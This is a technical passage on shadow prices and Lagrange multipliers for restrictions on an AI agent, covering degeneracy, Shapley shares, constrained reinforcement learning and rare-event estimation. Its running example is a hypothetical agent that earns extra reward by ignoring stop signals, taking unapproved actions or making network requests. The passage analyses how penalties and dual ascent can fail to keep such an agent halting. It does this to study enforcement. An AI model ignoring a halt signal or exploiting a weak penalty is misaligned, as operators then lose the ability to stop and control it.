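In linear programming, the problem at a limit of 10 is called degeneracy. A's part of the model has three unknowns, the number of unapproved actions of each type. At a limit of 9, three equations fix them: the total is 9 and the two less valuable types are at zero. At a limit of 10, a fourth equation also holds, because the agent has used all ten of its most valuable tasks. With more equations than unknowns, more than one multiplier is consistent with the same optimum. Pacaud (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Nonlinear Programming*, calls a problem degenerate when it has more than one multiplier.

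Introductions to the subject usually describe a single price. McCarl and Spreen (2020), in *Duality in Linear Programming*, introduce a linear program's dual variables, or multipliers, as the marginal values of the constraints' resources. Ho (2000), in *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming*, objects that this interpretation requires nondegeneracy, but real problems are often degenerate and textbooks almost never discuss the exception.

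Ho uses two prices instead. The buying price is the smallest optimal multiplier, which equals the rate at which the optimum rises when the limit increases. The selling price is the largest optimal multiplier, which equals the rate at which the optimum falls when the limit decreases. For A at a limit of 10, the buying price is 1 and the selling price is 5. Both are 5 at a limit of 9, and both are 1 at a limit of 11.

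The idea is older than Ho's paper. According to the summary of *Shadow Prices in Multiple Objective Linear Programming*, Strum did the original work on two-sided prices, Aucamp and Steinberg showed that the dual variables in a solver's output need not be shadow prices, and Akgül showed that small auxiliary programs can compute both prices.

Most solvers report how far each limit can move before the printed multiplier may change, and this range often shows which price the multiplier is. Ho proves that the multiplier is the buying price if the range allows the limit to rise, and the selling price if the range allows it to fall. For A at a limit of 10, the range allows a fall but no rise, so the printed 5 is only the selling price. To find the buying price, the operator can raise the limit slightly, solve again and divide the gain by the change in the limit.

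Gao (2019), in *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem*, proves that any multiplier is an upper bound on the shadow price and recommends the smallest one as the tightest bound. That advice suits an operator considering relaxing a restriction, but one who plans to tighten it needs the largest multiplier. In Gao's example, the multipliers range from 1 to 2. Relaxing the constraint by one unit gains 1, which matches the smallest multiplier, while tightening it by one unit loses 2, which matches the largest.

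Degeneracy may cause only limited problems in practice. *Linear programming sensitivity measured by the optimal value worst-case analysis* (2023) examines a related quantity, the rate at which the optimum can worsen when all the data vary within small intervals. In most of its test problems, the rate calculated from the single solution a solver returns was equal or close to the true value. The calculation clearly underestimated the rate on a few problems, and computing the rate exactly for degenerate problems is intractable in general.

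### Tasks that need both permissions

A and B can be ranked separately because no task needs both permissions. Suppose instead that an agent has 20 tasks a day, each worth 3, and each requires both an unapproved action and a network request. Both limits are 10, so the agent does 10 tasks and earns 30.

At charges $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, a task is worth doing if the two charges together are below 3. The upper bound from the dual problem is therefore

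$$g(\lambda_A,\lambda_B)=20\,\max\{0,\ 3-\lambda_A-\lambda_B\}+10\,(\lambda_A+\lambda_B).$$

The dual function's minimum is 30, and every pair of non-negative shadow prices that sum to 3 attains it. A solver could return 3 for A and 0 for B, 0 for A and 3 for B, or 1.5 for each, so every possible ranking of the two restrictions is consistent with some optimal pair.

Lifting either A or B alone gains nothing, because the other still stops the agent after ten tasks. Lifting both gains 30. Each restriction has a buying price of 0 and a selling price of 3. These prices are correct when one limit changes, but their sums are wrong when both change. Relaxing both limits by one unit gains 3, although the buying prices sum to 0. Tightening both by one unit loses 3, although the selling prices sum to 6.

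The remedy is to keep the whole set of optimal multipliers and apply a formula that Ho takes from earlier work. If the limits change in the direction $u=(u_A,u_B)$, the optimum changes at the rate

$$D_uV=\min_{\lambda\ \text{optimal}}\ \big(u_A\lambda_A+u_B\lambda_B\big).$$

For $u=(1,0)$ the minimum is 0, for $u=(1,1)$ it is 3, and for $u=(-1,-1)$ it is −3, which match the true changes.

Ho's worked example has the same structure. The program chooses the levels of four activities to meet three requirements at a minimum cost of 254. At the optimum, the first and third requirements both force the same activity up to the same level. The linear-programming package LINDO printed a price of 0 for the first requirement and 13.5 for the third (ignoring signs), while an experimental solver printed 18 for the first and 0 for the third. When Ho raised each requirement by 0.1, the cost rose by 1.8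 for the first and 1.35 for the third. Lowering either one alone saved nothing, but lowering both together, by 0.3 and 0.4, would save 5.4. A LINDO user who relied on the zero would wrongly conclude that the first requirement could be raised without increasing the cost.

The multipliers are also sensitive to tiny differences between the limits. If B's limit were 10.1 instead of 10, A's multiplier would be 3 and B's would be 0. If it were 9.9, these values would swap. The reward would change by at most 0.3.

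Restrictions can interact in the opposite way when either permission is enough for a task. Suppose the agent can do each of the 20 tasks with either an unapproved action or a network request, and each limit is 5. It again does ten tasks and earns 30. Lifting either restriction alone gains another 30, and so does lifting both. The multipliers are unique here, and each is 3.

### What the alternative measures rank

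Several methods improve on a raw multiplier. The table applies them to the original agent, which has no task that needs both permissions.

| Measure | A at 9 | A at 10 | A at 11 | B at 5 requests | B at 50 megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal multiplier | 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Buying price / selling price | 5 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| Price times limit | 45 | 10 to 50 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
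| Average price up to the plateau | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Gap from removing this restriction alone | 55 | 50 | 49 | 110 | 110 |

One-sided prices rank restrictions by the effect of a small change in a stated direction, which removes the ambiguity at a kink. At a limit of 10, loosening A would gain less return per unit than loosening B (1 against 2), but tightening A would lose more (5 against 2). The ranking still depends on the unit used for each limit, and it is calculated with the other limits held fixed.

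Multiplying the price by the limit gives a score that does not depend on the unit, so B scores 10 whether its limit is measured in requests or megabytes. A given percentage of the score approximates the gain from relaxing the limit by that percentage. Raising both limits by 10% gains 4.5 for A at a limit of 9 and 1 for B at a limit of 5, a tenth of their scores. The measure assumes that equal percentage changes are comparable, which is doubtful when one limit is strict and the other is loose. It also fails for a hard prohibition, which has a limit of zero and so would score zero and rank last even if it halved the agent's reward.

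The average price over a range is the gain from a relaxation divided by its size. It changes smoothly where the shadow price jumps, but someone has to choose the range. A at 9 averages 3 over two extra units, and B averages 2. Over ten extra units, A averages 1.4 and B still averages 2, which reverses the ranking. The choice of range makes sense when the operator has a particular relaxation in mind, such as going from 9 unapproved actions a day to 20, but then the total gain is just as easy to compute and needs no further interpretation. Like shadow prices, averages also depend on the units. B's 2 per request becomes 0.2 per megabyte, which puts it below A.

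Another measure is the gap from removing one restriction while the others stay in force, which other fields call a leave-one-out comparison. It avoids the unit problem and the ambiguity at kinks, but it can mislead when restrictions interact. If a task needs both permissions, each gap is zero even though the two restrictions together cause a loss of 30. If either permission is enough, each gap is 30, so the gaps add up to 60, twice the joint loss.

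Shapley shares, which come from cooperative game theory, do add up to the total loss. A restriction's share is the amount it lowers the optimum when the restrictions are imposed one at a time, averaged over every possible order. When no task needs both permissions, the shares equal the leave-one-out gaps. When tasks need both, the first restriction imposed causes the whole loss of 30 and the second adds nothing, so each restriction's share is 15. When either permission is enough, the second restriction causes the whole loss, and each share is again 15.

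| Measure, for each restriction | Task needs both permissions (limits of 10) | Either permission is enough (limits of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal multiplier | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Gain from lifting it alone | 0 | 30 |
| Loss from imposing it alone | 30 | 0 |
| Shapley share | 15 | 15 |

So opposite situations can produce identical Shapley shares. An operator who wants the agent to perform better has to lift both restrictions in the left-hand column, but only one in the right-hand column. The shares also depend on how the operator counts rules. If the network restriction consists of two separate rules with identical effects, say an address filter and a firewall, the three shares are 10 each where a task needs both permissions. Where either permission is enough, the approval rule's share is 20 and each network rule's is 5. The approval rule's share was 15 in both cases before the network restriction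 was counted as two rules, and nothing about the approval rule itself has changed. Calculating the shares for $n$ restrictions also requires the optimum for all $2^n$ combinations, or 1,024 for ten restrictions.

The leave-one-out gap is the natural choice for deciding whether to abolish a rule, provided the operator also computes the joint gap for any rules likely to affect the same tasks. One-sided prices are better for small adjustments, but they need a common unit, and the only sensible one is the harm each restriction prevents. Suppose the operator judges that one unapproved action does as much harm as four network requests. With limits of 9 and 5, relaxing A by one action gains 5 units of reward, or 1.25 per request's worth of harm, while relaxing B by one request gains 2, so B is the better one to relax. Measuring B in megabytes instead of requests gives the same answer, because the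 harm per unit shrinks by the same factor as the price.

### A correct price that does not determine the policy

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which replacing a restriction with a fixed penalty fails, even though the multiplier that sets the penalty is exactly right.

A robot moves between three locations, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it has to go to $R_1$ or $R_2$. From either, it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and as much of the rest as possible at $R_0$. One optimal policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every location, so the robot spends a third of its time at each.

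Each additional percentage point of time that the operator requires at $R_1$ or $R_2$ takes one percentage point away from $R_0$, so both shadow prices are 1. There is no kink here, so these prices are unique. Because the restrictions are minimums, the multipliers act as bonuses for time spent at $R_1$ and $R_2$.

With both bonuses at 1, the robot earns the same reward per step wherever it is, so every policy is optimal for the penalised reward, including one that never leaves $R_1$. No other fixed pair of bonuses makes the robot prefer the required behaviour either. If both are below 1, the robot returns to $R_0$ as often as it can, which is half the time. If one of them is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays at that location forever.

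Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the penalised reward at the optimal multiplier, but many other policies may maximise it too. The researchers expect this to be common. When only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, the penalised problem must have at least two optimal policies, because those randomised policies are optimal for it and so is at least one deterministic policy.

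The same is true of the office agent. With A's limit at 9, the price is 5, and an agent charged exactly 5 per unapproved action is indifferent between taking none of the ten most valuable ones and taking all of them, so it takes nine only because of the limit. At a limit of 10, where the kink is, the price could be anything from 1 to 5, and an agent charged 3 takes exactly the ten actions allowed. A fixed charge can therefore enforce the limit by itself only at the kink, which is also the only place where the price is not unique.

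Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose continuing to adjust the multipliers after training. They train a policy that takes the current multipliers as part of its input, so it can maximise the penalised reward for any multiplier values. While the robot is in use, dual ascent updates the multipliers according to how much time the robot has spent in each place. Each multiplier therefore records the accumulated shortfall for a location. It rises while the robot spends too little time there, and once it is high enough the robot goes there. They prove that, if some policy satisfies every requirement with some margin, the robot's long-run behaviour meets the requirements with probability one and earns a reward that falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size.

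In a run of 1,000 ten-step blocks on the three-location problem, the robot's policy at $R_1$ kept switching between always leaving and always staying. Neither policy meets the requirements, but the share of time at $R_1$ averaged over all the blocks was nonetheless one third. An operator who stopped the run at any point and deployed the current policy would get the wrong behaviour. Averaging all the policies from the run would also work in principle, but with neural networks it would require storing every version.

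In a larger test, a robot on a continuous map had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observe that harder requirements have higher multipliers on average. Ranking the requirements by their running multipliers would therefore rank them by difficulty, not by shadow price. All four shadow prices are zero, because the task has no reward apart from the requirements and relaxing any of them would gain nothing.

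### Relaxing restrictions until the price matches a stated cost

Ding and colleagues use shadow prices to set the limits. They relax each requirement by an amount $\xi$ until its shadow price equals the slope of $h(\xi)$, the operator's stated cost of relaxation. They call this point a resilient equilibrium, and their algorithm finds it by maximising reward minus relaxation cost over policies and relaxations together. An equilibrium exists under mild conditions and is unique if $h$ is strictly convex.

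For the office agent with limits of 9 on A and 5 on B, let the cost of relaxing either restriction by $\xi$ be $\xi^2$, so the slope of the cost is $2\xi$. B's relaxation stops at $\xi=1$, where the slope equals its price of 2, and its limit becomes 6. A's relaxation also stops at $\xi=1$, because its limit is then 10, where its price interval runs from 1 to 5 and includes the slope of 2.

An operator who can only guess at the cost of relaxing a rule gets a more dependable limit at the kink, where the shadow price is ambiguous, than where the price is unique. If the operator had stated a cost of $\alpha\xi^2$, A's limit would still end at exactly 10 for any $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2.5, whereas B's relaxation would fall from 2 requests to 0.4 over the same range.

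Stating a relaxation cost fixes the unit problem only if the cost function is converted along with the unit. Suppose the operator switches B to megabytes and keeps $h(\xi)=\xi^2$. The price is now 0.2, so relaxation stops at 0.1 megabytes, which is a hundredth of a request. To get the same result, the operator would have to restate the cost as $\xi^2/100$.

Ding and colleagues tested two algorithms. One adjusts the policy, the relaxation and the multiplier by ordinary gradient steps. The other adds a prediction step to damp oscillation. Their first test problem was a randomly generated CMDP with 20 states and 5 actions, small enough to compute the exact equilibrium for comparison. It required a discounted utility of 8, although no policy could reach more than about 5.56. With the relaxation cost $h(\xi)=\alpha\xi^2$, the algorithm with the prediction step converged to the exact solution for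 $\alpha=0.03$, 0.2 and 1. The plain gradient algorithm converged for the two larger values but oscillated at 0.03. A higher relaxation cost led to less relaxation, as the theory predicts. They used one fixed random seed, so the results don't show how much the outcome varies between runs.

Their second test was a discounted version of the three-location problem, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the discount weights sum to 10. Each step at the first monitored location counted 1 unit towards its requirement of 7, and each step at the second counted 1.2 units towards its requirement of 9. Meeting both would take 14.5 discounted steps, but only 10 were available. With a relaxation cost of $0.1(\xi_1^2+\xi_2^2)$, both algorithms relaxed one requirement more than the other, which Ding and colleagues describe as adapting to the difficulty of the constraints.

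Their parameters suggest a simpler explanation. Each step spent at either monitored location means one fewer step at the third. The price is therefore 1 per unit for the first requirement and $1/1.2$, or about 0.83, for the second, where each step counts as 1.2 units. The slope of the relaxation cost is $0.2\xi$, which equals these prices at relaxations of 5 and about 4.2. If the second location had also counted 1 unit per step, both relaxations would be 5, even though its requirement was higher. The difference comes entirely from the factor of 1.2, which is the same unit effect as counting network traffic in megabytes.

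A quadratic cost also has a slope of zero at $\xi=0$, so the algorithm relaxes every binding restriction at least slightly. That may be acceptable for patrol times, but not for a rule that an agent must halt on a stop signal. To keep a hard prohibition, the operator has to exclude it from the procedure or give it a relaxation cost whose slope at $\xi=0$ exceeds its shadow price. In the introduction's example, where ignoring a stop signal gains 50, the cost of the first ignored signal would have to exceed 50, however rarely the signal arrives.

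## Restrictions that bind rarely

In the introduction's example, a stop signal arrives in one episode in a thousand, and ignoring it would earn the agent 50 extra units of reward. The halting rule makes no difference in the other 999 episodes, so a learning algorithm gets very little evidence about how much reward the agent loses by following it. The shadow price still exists, but its size depends on how the operator words the limit, and a training run can end with an estimate far from it.

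### Two prices for one rule

Let $d$ limit the expected number of ignored signals per episode. At most one signal arrives per episode, and there is no discounting. If $V_0$ is the expected reward of an agent that always obeys, then

$$V(d)=\begin{cases}V_0+50d & 0\le d\le 0.001\\ V_0+0.05 & d\ge 0.001.\end{cases}$$

For $d$ between 0 and 0.001, the best policy ignores just enough signals to reach the limit, and the shadow price is 50. Above 0.001, the shadow price is 0 because even an agent that ignores every signal stays within the limit. The gap is 0.05 per episode at $d=0$ and 0.025 at $d=0.0005$.

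The operator could instead limit the fraction $f$ of signals that the agent ignores. The curve is then $V_0+0.05f$, and the shadow price is 0.05. Relaxing the limit by one unit takes the agent from ignoring no signals to ignoring all of them, which adds only 0.001 ignored signals per episode.

The price of 50 is what the agent gains each time it carries on while a signal is on, so it is also the smallest penalty per ignored signal that cancels the gain. The price of 0.05 is what the operator gives up per episode, on average, by requiring the agent to obey every signal. Over a million episodes, with about 1,000 signals, that comes to about 50,000 units. The operator needs the 0.05 to decide whether that loss is acceptable, but with 0.05 as the penalty per ignored signal, the agent would ignore every signal.

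The two wordings also have different effects when the frequency of signals changes. A limit of $d=0.0005$ lets the agent ignore half of the signals at the original frequency, but only 5% if signals become ten times as common. If signals instead become ten times rarer, the limit is slack and the agent may ignore them all. A limit of $f=0.5$ lets the agent ignore half of the signals at any frequency.

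### A limit of zero

At $d=0$ the rule is a hard prohibition, so strict feasibility fails and the multiplier has no ceiling. The dual function is

$$g(\lambda)=V_0+0.001\,\max\{0,\ 50-\lambda\}.$$

The dual function falls until $\lambda$ reaches 50 and is flat after that, so every multiplier of 50 or more is optimal. A solver can therefore correctly return 5,000, but that value shows only that the shadow price of the first ignored signal is at most 5,000.

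An operator can still find the shadow price by trying fixed penalties. If the agent ignores signals at a penalty of 30 and obeys them at 500, the price lies in between, and halving a range from 0 to 500 nine times narrows it to within 1 unit. In each trial, the operator has to see how a trained agent responds to a signal.

Dual ascent doesn't narrow the range in this way, because the measured cost can never fall below a limit of zero. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) points out that the multiplier can then only rise. Whenever the agent breaks the rule, the policy's gradient grows in proportion to the multiplier, which makes training unstable. In the stop-signal example, suppose the agent keeps exploring at random and so ignores 1% of signals. Its multiplier rises for as long as training lasts, so its final value depends on when the operator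 stops the run.

*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that a multiplier is a ratio between two quantities that may be hard to compare. Both papers replace the multiplier with a budget in the objective's units and look for the best budget at which some policy satisfies the constraints. Comparing that budget with the optimum without the rule gives the value gap, but not the shadow price.

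No policy can satisfy a limit of $d=0$ if the halt command fails 1% of the time whatever the agent does, because the lowest attainable cost is then 0.00001. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) considers robots with unavoidable noise of this kind. Over an infinite horizon, their probability of never failing is typically zero from every starting state, so this probability cannot be used to rank the states. *EigenSafe* instead uses the rate at which the probability of having had no failures shrinks with each step. For the faulty halt command, that probability is multiplied by 0.99999 each episode, which leaves a 37% chance of no failures after 100,000 episodes. A command that failed twice as often would have a factor of 0.99998, so an operator could tell the two apart even though both are certain to fail eventually.

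### Counting rare events

To keep an agent within $d=0.0005$, an algorithm has to estimate how often the agent ignores a signal. The table shows how well it can do this from ordinary episodes if the agent ignores every signal. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimated frequency divided by the true frequency.

| Episodes | Expected signals | Chance of seeing none | Relative error |
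|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 316% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 100,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

If the agent ignores only half of the signals, 10,000 episodes contain about five violations and the relative error is 45%, and this error grows as violations become rarer.

*Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risks, uses Chebyshev's inequality to show why ordinary sampling fails for rare events. If the probability $p$ of an event is estimated from $n$ independent runs, the chance that the relative error exceeds $\epsilon$ is at most $\sigma^2/(\epsilon^2p^2n)$, where $\sigma^2=p(1-p)$ is the variance of a single run. The required number of runs therefore grows in proportion to $1/p$. At $p=0.001$, the inequality guarantees a relative error of at most 10% with 95% confidence after about 2 million runs. A normal approximation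 gives about 380,000.

Measuring the value gap directly is harder still. Suppose the total reward varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, for reasons unrelated to the signal. An operator who compares the average rewards of an agent with the rule and one without it needs about 8 million episodes from each to measure a gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.005.

### Dual ascent between signals

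Suppose the limit is 0.0005 and the algorithm updates the multiplier after every batch of 100 episodes. In a batch without an ignored signal, the measured cost is 0 and the multiplier falls by $0.0005\eta$. One ignored signal raises the measured cost to 0.01, and the multiplier rises by $0.0095\eta$, which is 19 times as much.

With a step size of $\eta=1{,}000$, a batch with no signal lowers the multiplier by 0.5, and a batch with an ignored signal raises it by 9.5. If the multiplier starts at zero, it stays there for about ten batches until the agent ignores a signal, then jumps to 9.5 and starts to fall. There is a 15% chance that the next 19 batches contain no signal, which would return it to zero. It gains 0.5 per batch on average, so it takes roughly 10,000 episodes to reach 50.

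Suppose the policy always adapts immediately to the current multiplier. Above 50, the agent obeys every signal, so the measured cost is zero whether or not signals arrive, and the multiplier falls again. Just below 50, the agent goes back to ignoring every signal, but the multiplier keeps falling until one arrives. About one time in seven, it reaches 40 before that happens. The next ignored signal usually raises the multiplier by 9.5, so it jumps from just under 50 to just under 60. A step size of 100 would reduce the jumps to about 1 unit, but the multiplier would take about 100,000 episodes to climb to 50.

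A real policy adapts slowly, and it has only the same few episodes from which to learn how to respond to signals. Stooke and colleagues describe the standard update as integral control, in which the multiplier accumulates past overshoots, and they found that it oscillated a quarter of a cycle out of phase with the cost. The terms they add to damp the oscillation use the same measured cost, so these terms would also receive long runs of zeros when the signal is rare.

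### How much data the theory asks for

Theorems on learning a CMDP from samples express the difficulty through the strict-feasibility margin $\zeta$, the largest amount by which any policy can stay below the limit. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, consider a learner that can query a simulator but doesn't know the transition probabilities. They bound the number of samples it needs to come within $\epsilon$ of the best reward, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is

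$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}\ \text{ if the policy may exceed the limit by }\epsilon,\qquad
\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ if it may not exceed it at all.}$$

The bound for the lenient case matches the known requirement for learning without any restriction. In the strict case, Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the factor $1/\zeta^2$ on the hardest problems.

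That factor arises because the learner solves the problem with a slightly tighter limit to be sure of respecting the true one. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, used this tightening to cut the number of samples needed for zero violation from order $1/\epsilon^5$ to order $1/\epsilon^2$. But tightening reduces reward at a rate equal to the multiplier, which can be as large as a constant divided by $\zeta$. To lose no more than $\epsilon$ of reward, the learner can tighten only by an amount proportional to $\epsilon\zeta$. It then has to estimate costs at least that accurately, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error.

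Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the argument to several restrictions. In their strict bound, the number of samples also grows with the cube of the number of restrictions, though they suspect this can be improved. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same $1/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ factor for long-run average rewards. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, also find it for an agent that has no simulator and must gather its data by acting.

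For the halting rule, the most cautious policy obeys every signal, so the margin $\zeta$ equals the limit $d$. Tightening the limit from 0.05 to 0.0005 multiplies the strict bound by 10,000, and at $d=0$ the bound is infinite. The bound overstates the difficulty of this example, where the multiplier is 50 at any limit below 0.001 and doesn't grow as the margin shrinks. Estimating a violation frequency of $d$ to a given relative accuracy takes a number of episodes proportional to $1/d$, so the same tightening multiplies the number of episodes needed by 100.

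The lenient bound is weaker than it looks. If the signal appears with frequency 0.001 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the agent may exceed the limit by ten times the signal's frequency, so an agent that ignores every signal still satisfies the bound. The guarantee is useful only if $\epsilon$ is well below 0.001.

An operator who knows that halting always satisfies the rule can avoid the estimation problem by demanding full obedience. This lowers reward by 0.025 units per episode compared with the optimum at $d=0.0005$. When a restriction rarely binds, its strictest version may reduce reward only slightly, and using a small allowance exactly may take more statistical effort than the allowance is worth.

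### Limits on the tail

A limit on the expected cost allows a few enormous violations if it allows many small ones with the same average. An agent that uploads 10 megabytes in every episode and an agent that uploads 10,000 megabytes in one episode out of a thousand, and nothing in the rest, both average 10 megabytes per episode.

A chance limit caps the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some threshold. If at most 0.05% of episodes may exceed 100 megabytes, the steady uploader complies but the occasional one doesn't. Under this limit, an upload of 101 megabytes counts the same as one of 10,000. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) does reflect size, because it is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. At $\alpha=1\%$, it is 10 megabytes for the steady uploader and 1,000 for the occasional one.

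A stop signal that the agent either obeys or ignores has no such variation in size, so a chance limit on ignoring it is the same as the limit on expected ignored signals, and its price is again 50. For CVaR, let $q$ be the probability of an ignored signal in an episode. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\{1,\ q/\alpha\}.$$

At $\alpha=0.01$, a CVaR limit of 0.05 corresponds to $d=0.0005$, and the shadow price is 0.5 per unit of CVaR. This is the third shadow price for the same rule, and it differs from the first two only because the unit is different.

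At a stricter $\alpha$ of 0.0005, the price can underestimate the gain from relaxing the limit, which never happens in an ordinary CMDP. Once the agent ignores half of its signals, the worst 0.05% of episodes consist entirely of ignored signals, so ignoring the other half can't raise the CVaR any further. Under a CVaR limit of 0.9, the agent earns 0.0225 above $V_0$, and the price is 0.025. Relaxing the limit to 1 permits everything, and the agent gains another 0.0275. Multiplying the price by the change in the limit gives a predicted gain of only 0.0025, too low by a factor of 11. As with a limit on the highest cost, $V$ need not be concave here. Training methods attach multipliers to CVaR limits anyway, and *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a primal-dual objective that does so. Reading such a multiplier as a price requires a separate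 argument.

Tail limits do nothing to reduce the sampling problem, and CVaR can make it worse. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, compare how noisy the constraint estimates are with $N$ episodes. For a chance limit, the relative variance (the square of the relative error) grows as $1/(pN)$, where $p$ is the probability of exceeding the threshold, and for CVaR it grows as $1/(\alpha N)$. They propose a third limit that uses only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of an episode's cost:

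$$\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(\ell-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu\le\ell .$$

Cantelli's inequality guarantees that any policy that satisfies this constraint exceeds the threshold $\ell$ with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the distribution of its costs. The relative variance of the estimate is of order $1/(fN)$, where $f$ is now the fraction of episodes with any cost. Battery use is positive in every episode, so $f$ is 1 and the estimate stays stable however small $\alpha$ is. When the only cost is an ignored stop signal, $f$ equals $p$ and the variance does not improve.

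The Cantelli limit can also be much stricter than the operator intended. When the agent can only obey or ignore a signal, the chance limit is the same for any threshold between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.0005$, the chance limit lets the agent ignore half of its signals, while the Cantelli limit with a threshold of 0.5 lets it ignore only an eighth.

Tangri and Calliess tested the method, which they call Canary, on three simulated tasks with $\alpha=2\%$ and 30 training runs per task. Canary's average breach rate stayed within 2% in all runs of a walking robot on a battery budget, and in 87% of runs on each of two navigation tasks. A method that used the chance limit directly stayed within 2% in 0%, 0% and 7% of runs on the three tasks, and the better of two CVaR methods did so in 0%, 87% and 53%. On the walking robot, Canary breached the limit in only 0.2% of episodes, a tenth of the allowed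 rate, and earned a reward of 81. The chance-limit method earned 203, with a breach rate of 3.0%. Some of Canary's lost reward comes from its cautious approximation, so a value gap measured with Canary would overstate the reward lost to the restriction. Even the 2% breach rate allowed in these tests is 20 times the frequency of the stop signal.

A convenient assumption about the distribution of costs can't replace data when estimating how often a restriction is breached. For example, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as Canary's costs on the walking robot predicts a breach rate of about one in a billion, which is roughly 2 million times too low.

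Extreme value theory is a more careful way to extrapolate. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it to estimate the far tail of the loss distribution from less extreme losses. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a tail distribution to a small set of extreme samples. Because single samples can sway the fit, it adds stored samples from earlier policies, reweighted to suit the current one. Both approaches need costs that vary in size. An operator can learn something about enormous uploads from large ones, but can't learn about ignored halt signals from a record that shows only that others were obeyed. Recording how many seconds the agent takes to halt could provide a graded cost.

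### Making the rare event common

The operator usually controls the stop signal and can send it more often during training. If the signal arrives in half of all episodes, the operator weights each episode with a signal by $0.001/0.5=0.002$ and each one without by $0.999/0.5=1.998$, which restores the original frequencies. For an agent that ignores every signal, 10,000 episodes now contain about 5,000 violations, and the relative error falls from 32% to 1%. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million episodes to reach the same error.

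Staged signals help even more with measuring the value gap. If a signal arrives in every test episode, the gap between an agent that halts and one that doesn't is 50 instead of 0.05. With the same background variation as before, measuring it with a standard error of 10% takes eight episodes of each agent instead of 8 million. The operator then multiplies the result by the signal's known frequency, 0.001, to recover the original gap. If that frequency is uncertain, so is the original gap, but the price of 50 doesn't depend on it.

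Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, apply a similar idea to robots. Before training on the task, they collect examples of violations under controlled conditions and use them to train a critic, a network that estimates the probability of a future violation. Whenever this estimate exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over. In simulation, the method traded off task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method, and on a physical robot it did so 3 times more efficiently. The threshold and the recovery policy enforce the restriction, so the method doesn't produce a shadow price.

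Staging doesn't work for rare events that come from the agent's own random choices, such as skipping an approval once in a million runs under identical conditions. Importance sampling can help. The operator runs an altered agent that misbehaves more often, and weights each run by its probability under the original agent divided by its probability under the altered one. According to *Safe Start*, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$ for well-designed schemes in favourable settings.

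Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, do this for language models by adjusting the weights of a copy of the model until the copy produces the event often. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million in their most easily verified set, counting the compute used to train the altered model. The savings may be smaller for events closer to the stop signal's frequency. They cite another importance-sampling method that gained a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with a probability of about one in 10,000.

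The estimates are imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the average 95th-percentile error for events with a probability below one in 10 million was 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. Estimates this coarse can separate a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, but not an agent that ignores half of its signals from one that ignores all of them.

Importance sampling can also fail without warning. If the altered model rarely produces some variant of the event that the original model does produce, the estimate is usually too low, but occasionally a single run with a huge weight makes it far too high. Long outputs make this worse, because the weight of a run is the product of its per-token ratios. A ratio of 1.01 per token compounds to about 145 over 500 tokens. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026)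 constrains the altered distribution so that the estimate has finite variance, but cautions that this doesn't guarantee stable results with a fixed number of samples. In training, the problem recurs with every policy update. As the agent learns to comply, the event becomes rarer and the operator has to rebuild the altered model.

A conditional limit, which offsets ignored signals against obeyed ones as in the introduction, deals with a different part of the trouble. If the agent may ignore half of its signals, the two costs are 0.5 and −0.5. The optimal multiplier is still 50. But an episode without a signal now has a cost exactly equal to the limit, so the multiplier stays where it is during quiet batches instead of sinking. An ignored signal raises it and an obeyed signal lowers it by the same amount. (A separate multiplier for the states in which the signal is on could also hold its value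 between signals.)

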